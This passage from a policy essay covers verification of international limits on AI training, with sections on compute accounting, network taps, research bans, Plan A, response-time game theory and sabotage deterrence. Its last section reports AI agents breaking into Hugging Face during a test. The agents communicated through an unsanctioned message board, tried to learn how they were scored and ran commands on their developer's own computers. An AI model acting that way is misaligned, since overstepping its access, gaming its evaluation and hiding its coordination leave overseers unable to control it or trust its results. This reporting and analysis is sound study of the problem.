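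| 10²⁵ | Notification (EU) | 50 years | 10 months | 3 days |

An owner could link several small clusters, and ten clusters of 16 would reach the proposed ban's threshold in six months. This is why the limit is 16, though it looks extreme compared with a site like Colossus 2.

Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they thought setting a limit too high was far worse than setting it too low. Many models close to the frontier in 2025 took only slightly more than 10²⁴ calculations to train. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would have stopped both. Companies could keep running their existing models, but they would lose most of the benefit of training better ones.

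If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a limit ten times lower also stays effective about two years longer as methods improve. But more sites can break it. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can reach the proposed ban's threshold in a month, and outsiders often miss sites of that size, so this treaty would depend far more on tracking chips than on finding buildings.

### Checking what the chips have done

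Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish that none were used in a forbidden training run. One method is *compute accounting*, in which the owner records everything the chips do, inspectors check the records, and the owner then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents provides 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. Running at a fifth of their theoretical speed, the chips need about 694,000 chip-hours to perform 10²⁴ calculations. To rule out a hidden run of that size, the owner would have to account for almost 97% of the site's chip-hours. At a site ten times as large, the figure would be 99.7%.

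Inspectors would not need to repeat all that work. They could choose entries at random and rerun them with the same code and data on computers that both sides trust. If a fraction q of the entries is false and they rerun n of them, then

chance of catching a false entry = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A forbidden run hidden at the smaller site would make about 3.2% of the entries false, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them with 92 reruns. They would need about 930 reruns for the same chance at the larger site. These figures assume that entries cover equal amounts of work and that rerunning a false entry always exposes it.

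The second assumption is the hard one to satisfy. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs, and a cheat could design code and data to pass the test. The owner could also understate how efficiently the chips work. If they run at 40% of theoretical speed and the register lists 30%, it leaves out a quarter of their work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to identify six largely independent ways of catching such a cheat. It covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

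| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A log of what each chip ran | A state might defeat them |
| Taps on network cables | Data that does not match the declared work | Existing designs need more development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing missing from the register | Tests that can resist a skilled cheat are not ready |
| Whistleblower programmes | A violation that staff know about | Loyal or frightened staff may stay silent |
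| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Violations at declared or secret sites | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The three methods that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, although they found a plausible way to address every problem they identified. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a similar timetable, in which most methods need years of work but a secure device that sits beside an existing chip could be ready in less than two years.

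How feasible network taps are depends on where inspectors put them. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping a data centre's links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price. Far more data passes between the chips inside, so inspectors would probably have to introduce taps there in stages. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design from 2026, combines taps with sampled records and reruns in an isolated cluster, because its author doubts that totals such as the amount of training compute would be enough on their own.

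Inspectors could also limit how much data the cables carry, instead of reading that data. The chips in a group of 128 might have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to everything outside the group. The slow link could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when many groups train one model together. This needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

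If other checks fail, inspectors can have the chips switched off. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than confirming what a running chip is doing, so an agreement reached in a hurry might begin with many chips switched off.

A nuclear inspector who misses a visit can weigh the uranium later, because it stays in its container. None of these methods gives AI inspectors the same advantage, because only records remain once a chip-hour has been used. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 10²⁶ calculations in one month, the IAEA's target interval for checking the most sensitive nuclear material. That is a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty, and the resulting model would fit on a portable drive.

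### Verifying limits on research

Limits on hardware lose their effect as methods improve, so the draft treaty would also prohibit some AI research. This ban is the hardest part of the treaty to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed around half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Such experiments would fit in a cluster half the size of the smallest the treaty would monitor.

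The research is easier to detect than that suggests, because researchers eventually need more chips to test their ideas at large scale. There are also few people who can advance the frontier, perhaps tens of thousands. Scher guesses that banning the research would reduce effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

His catalogue, published in June 2026, lists 28 mechanisms for checking or supporting compliance:

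| Target | Number | Highest priority |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers |
| Declared organisations that might break the rules | 12 | Code review by AI |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research |

Several of these measures have precedents. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The country's nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Reviewing training runs helps even against a covert team that might discover a better method on a few hidden chips. The team would want a large cluster to exploit the method, and if inspectors see every training run on the large clusters, the team can't use the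 method there without revealing it.

Scher considers secret data centres the greatest difficulty, and AI that can do research would make them harder to detect, because a covert project would need fewer skilled people who might report it. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a team of 100 would have a 63% chance of exposure that year, but a team of ten only about 10%. Automation would therefore weaken whistleblowing and interviews, the methods closest to being ready for use. Biopreparat's long secrecy suggests that 1% is much too high for a closed state.

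The measures in the catalogue would intrude heavily on privacy. They include monitoring software on researchers' computers, reviews before publication, lie detectors, sting operations and automatic scanning of what people ask AI models. Governments could use these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents, as Scher acknowledges. He prefers automated reviewers that report only suspected violations and pass cases to a human when necessary. Such reviewers would protect trade secrets better than a resident inspector does, but both sides would have to trust the reviewing AI, and a skilled programmer might fool it.

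### Plan A and its critics

The most complete proposal is *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the plan delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

In the plan summarized by hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, the United States and China first declare their computing hardware. The world then pauses new training while inspectors check that chips run only existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules on open research, which also require leading companies to give outsiders access to their models.

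*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology governments need to monitor each other's data centres would take one or two years to prepare. Under the plan, governments raise a shared limit on AI capability from the early 2030s, then hold it for several years at about the level of the most brilliant people so that AI can help work out how to make more powerful systems safe.

To deter cheating, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running.

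Several objections are political. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president cannot commit the country to such a scheme alone, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts would hear property claims.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would want the agreement, since it may not expect to fall behind. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement. The essay also objects that the plan has no way to settle disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release, regulators disagree about whether this is safe, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. The same author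 replied that this would still be better than no agreement, and invited better suggestions.

Taps and registers will sometimes produce ambiguous results. A power reading is much weaker evidence of forbidden training than radar is of a missile launch. Without agreed rules of evidence, each government would judge the other's explanation for itself, with its own data centres at stake.

Punishing a violation might also hurt the country that carries out the punishment. The plan lets countries keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what they owned before the agreement. Forethought calculates that destroying the active data centres would cut China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth. China would therefore have a strong reason not to carry out its threat to destroy them.

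Others object to the surveillance, because monitors would have physical access to almost everything people and companies ask AI to do. Under the essay's figures, private services, which keep no record of users' requests, could use up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while services without this protection could use up to 100 billion, a million times as many. The scenario's author replied that the plan could work with a much larger private share.

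The plan's openness about research divides even people who want AI to slow down. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that publishing better algorithms would help somebody build a dangerous system on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what researchers may tell one another. A defender answered that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. Another participant noted that secrecy has its own problem, because if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of a very efficient method and either could run it in secret. The disagreement depends on how much a small hidden project could do with a published method, and the evidence on methods that work only at large scale is still too limited to settle it.

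### What exists in December 2026

AI companies currently make safety commitments voluntarily and choose which outside evaluators to admit. Even METR, one such evaluator, could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic. A foreign government would gain little assurance from an inspection on those terms.

Interest in stronger verification methods is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the organisers of a meeting on AI verification, notes that leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly said they would prefer a collective slowdown, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says researchers are now developing pilot systems, for example to prove that a cluster is only running models, not training them.

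The American think tank IFP recommends that the United States and China use their bilateral dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures. The dialogue is not a treaty negotiation, and the recommendation implies that much of the preparation remains to be done. If the monitoring technology takes one or two years to prepare, as *Plan A* assumes, governments that wait for a crisis before paying for it will have to start by relying on inspectors and cameras and keeping machines switched off.

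## Whether a warning leaves enough time to respond

Inspectors and satellites only supply information. To slow a dangerous project, officials have to believe the information, agree on a response and carry it out. The response time in the earlier formula includes the time for all three steps.

Officials can be slow to accept a warning even when the evidence is good. After American and British aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet bomb, some senior American officials did not accept that their country's nuclear monopoly was over until they saw further evidence, according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute. AI will probably offer no equivalent of those dust samples, the essay argues. Neither the United States nor China is likely to have intelligence that shows when the other has built superintelligence, and even its builders may take a while to recognise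 it.

Authorities also need time to agree on a response and carry it out. Japanese police had chemical traces of sarin four months before Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway, but they were still preparing their raid when the attack happened. A government acting against a rival would also have to consider how that rival might retaliate.

### An agreement that weakens as compute grows

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled how response time could decide whether an agreement to pause AI survives. In the model, a leading country and a follower both stop improving their AI but keep adding computers, as they would under *Plan A*. Either could restart in secret, and the other would have to notice and restart too before it lost its position.

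The follower begins six months behind the leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from *diffusion*, the spread of ideas from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. Diffusion slows as the follower runs out of ideas to copy, so if the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up.

During the pause, the gap between the two countries' AI stays the same while their compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research only twice as fast, so the follower's potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that cheats after two years does its own research four times as fast as one that cheats on the first day. It catches up in 5.74 months, which is a little under half the time a first-day cheater needs, rather than a quarter, because extra compute does not speed up diffusion.

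This means that L in the warning-time formula shrinks every month, even though neither country's AI has changed. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover cheating would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later, when catching up would take only 8.61 months.

Gan then works out whether both governments would still want the agreement. In the main example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival does not respond in time. A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. A cheat whom the other side catches in time ends up in a race. If p is the chance of that happening, cheating does not pay as long as

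2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

This requires p to be at least 32%. The less time inspectors have, the more intensively they must monitor to reach that figure. At the price Gan assumes for monitoring, the cost to each country is

cost = 10.34 / months left to respond

Neither country will give up more than 1.5, because that is all it gains by cooperating instead of racing. The agreement therefore needs at least 6.89 months of response time.

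| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

Catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for it.

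A 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but it leaves a 68% chance that the cheat succeeds. That would hardly reassure a government that thought one success would be fatal. If the government insisted on catching at least half of all attempts, monitoring would cost 1.56 on the first day, and neither country would sign.

The date also moves a lot when Gan changes one input at a time:

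| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The other country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
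| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never |

Each month a government needs to restart its own programme shortens the agreement by about four months. Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. With cheaper monitoring, cooperation is still worthwhile at month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. The example stops applying then, because a country that cheated later would not catch up before the pause ended.

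These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not forecast how long a treaty would last. Gan took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, but assumed the growth of compute, the cost of monitoring and a fixed 12-month window for responding to a secret advance by the leader. The payoffs are also assumed, including a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and a 40% chance if both race. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

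Changing the risks can change the result completely. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, racing is so dangerous that the leader would at first rather be overtaken than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, and cooperation becomes possible at month 6.1. Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 10.4.

In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a decisive loss, which may be too pessimistic. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The follower wins only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because it can attack while ahead.

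The link between growing compute and shrinking response time is more convincing than any of the dates. It also strengthens Davidson's case for limiting chips, because catch-up time would stop falling if neither country added compute. *Plan A* adds chips during a five-year pause, which would last past every date in the table.

### When a visible build-up invites attack

A government that doubts it could respond in time may decide to act early. A *preventive war* is a war that a state starts to keep a rival from becoming stronger. Many scholars think a large and rapid shift in power is enough to cause one. If they are right, a visible build-up is dangerous for everybody.

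In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) pointed out that most such shifts come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. If its rivals can see the decision perfectly, they can threaten to attack before the investment pays off. The government expects this and does not invest, so peace holds. If the government can hide the investment, it may be tempted to keep it secret until it is too late for rivals to stop it. Its rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that any project exists.

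A hypothetical example shows how weak that evidence can be. Suppose a government thinks a rival's secret weapon would be ten times as bad for it as a preventive war, and that the war would certainly prevent the weapon. It will then prefer war whenever it thinks the chance of a secret project is above 10%. If its estimates are accurate, almost nine in ten attacks launched at just over 10% will be against a rival with no secret project.

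Debs and Monteiro applied their argument to the Iraq War in a guest post on the international relations blog The Duck of Minerva. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction that it then failed to find. Iraq had disguised Al Hakam for years, which probably made its later denials harder to believe.

Uncertainty can also restrain governments. According to *Peaceful Uncertainty*, the usual models predict too many wars because they assume that states know how power will shift. Governments have to estimate this from past and present capabilities, and they find war less attractive when they are unsure they will fall behind. Doubt about how much a rival's secret project would matter can therefore discourage an attack, even though doubt about whether the project exists can encourage one.

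AI creates both kinds of doubt. Satellites can find the largest data centres, but they can't show whether anyone has decided to use them for military dominance. An observer therefore sees enough to be alarmed without being sure of that decision, which is far from the perfect visibility in Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case.

Specialists disagree about which part of this situation is most dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that faster and more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replies that racing itself makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any country destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal in a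 first strike. Karl Mueller points out that even if Fearon is right, a government might still attack if it believed its rival was about to gain that ability.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that seems likely to give its owner complete dominance. They hope the fear of sabotage will create a stable standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think an attacker would start with spying and covert sabotage, and could go on to cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. They also warn that an openly declared "Manhattan Project" for AI would invite such attacks.

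MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, rather than on retaliating afterwards as nuclear deterrence does. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The 2025 strikes on that programme also show a drawback of sabotage, because they left inspectors unable to say where Iran's enriched uranium was.

Superintelligence deterrence works only if rivals can tell when a project has become dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they probably can't. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, as DeepSeek's R1 showed, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it. Analysts would also have to follow many laboratories at once. Spying could raise tensions too, since a spy who learns how far a rival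 has got may also learn how to catch up.

Arnold describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack without cause. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to act until it was too late. In a crisis, each side might also strike first because it expected the other to do so.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest attacking when a rival uses thousands of AI systems to do AI research without people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this would be about the last moment anyone could react. Automation increases gradually, so a company could keep moving towards that threshold without ever clearly crossing it. MIRI also finds the argument about inspections circular, because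 the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give automated research months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. Davidson's median estimate is consistent with this, since ten doublings of software would take about three years if the first took six months. But his range includes much faster progress, and Anthropic's recent acceleration became clear only when METR examined the company's unreleased models. A foreign government without that access might not recognize such an acceleration until much of the time to respond had passed.

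They also argue that a threat can deter without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down its power grid. A state could also use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far. This is plausible when the rival moves slowly enough to notice the warning and stop.

Researchers also disagree about whether sabotage would stop a project. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. MIRI expects attacks mostly to cause delay, because developers whose model is damaged can resume from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the MIRI essay describes, American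 and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped AI development.

Fear of retaliation might also deter a state from attacking a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a 2018 American policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might consider that risk worse than letting the United States get ahead in AI.

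Delaney's later review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put rough probabilities on the steps. He thought it 70% likely that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These are personal judgements, but they show that several things have to go right after a warning arrives.

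MIRI would have governments respond much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres. Outsiders can see those activities, and governments would not have to judge a model's abilities before responding. But this would also delay much of the useful AI that the same chips could provide.

Others would rather reduce the need for a fast response. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also seeks to discourage conflict by making the United States' AI industry more resilient. A country confident that it could survive a rival's breakthrough or sabotage could wait for better evidence before responding.

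The two approaches conflict over how well to protect data centres. MAIM depends on their remaining vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. But weak security makes it easier to steal a model's weights. If thieves or spies already have a copy, destroying the data centre that trained the model does not remove the danger.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to a lawsuit

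Institutions had a real warning to respond to in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. According to an OpenAI account that thezvi quotes in *AI #195*, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July.

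The table counts from 19 July, the most exact date available for the July events.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | 30 |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | 63 |
| 1 October | That pause ends | 74 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 120 |

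The August pause, which Axios covered in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, applied to only part of the company's training. The September pause was broader, but it followed a new incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. We therefore can't treat the 63 days as the time OpenAI took to respond to the July break-in.

California's lawsuit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Both pauses had ended by the time the state filed it. Four months is not a long time for a government to prepare a major case, but on METR's faster recent trend, the length of task that AI can complete doubles in about that time.

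OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The first announced pause came about a month after the July events. Most of that time presumably went on investigating what had happened, deciding what to do and preparing to do it, so technical improvements can remove only a small part of such a delay.

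The OpenAI case shows that a company can stop some of its work within weeks, without a treaty or court order, when the danger comes from its own systems, though one case can't establish a typical response time. OpenAI owned the computers and could examine the agents' records. A government facing a rival's covert project would have neither advantage, and would need to persuade allies or risk a conflict before it could act. A more frightening incident might lead to a faster decision but leave less time to correct a mistaken one.
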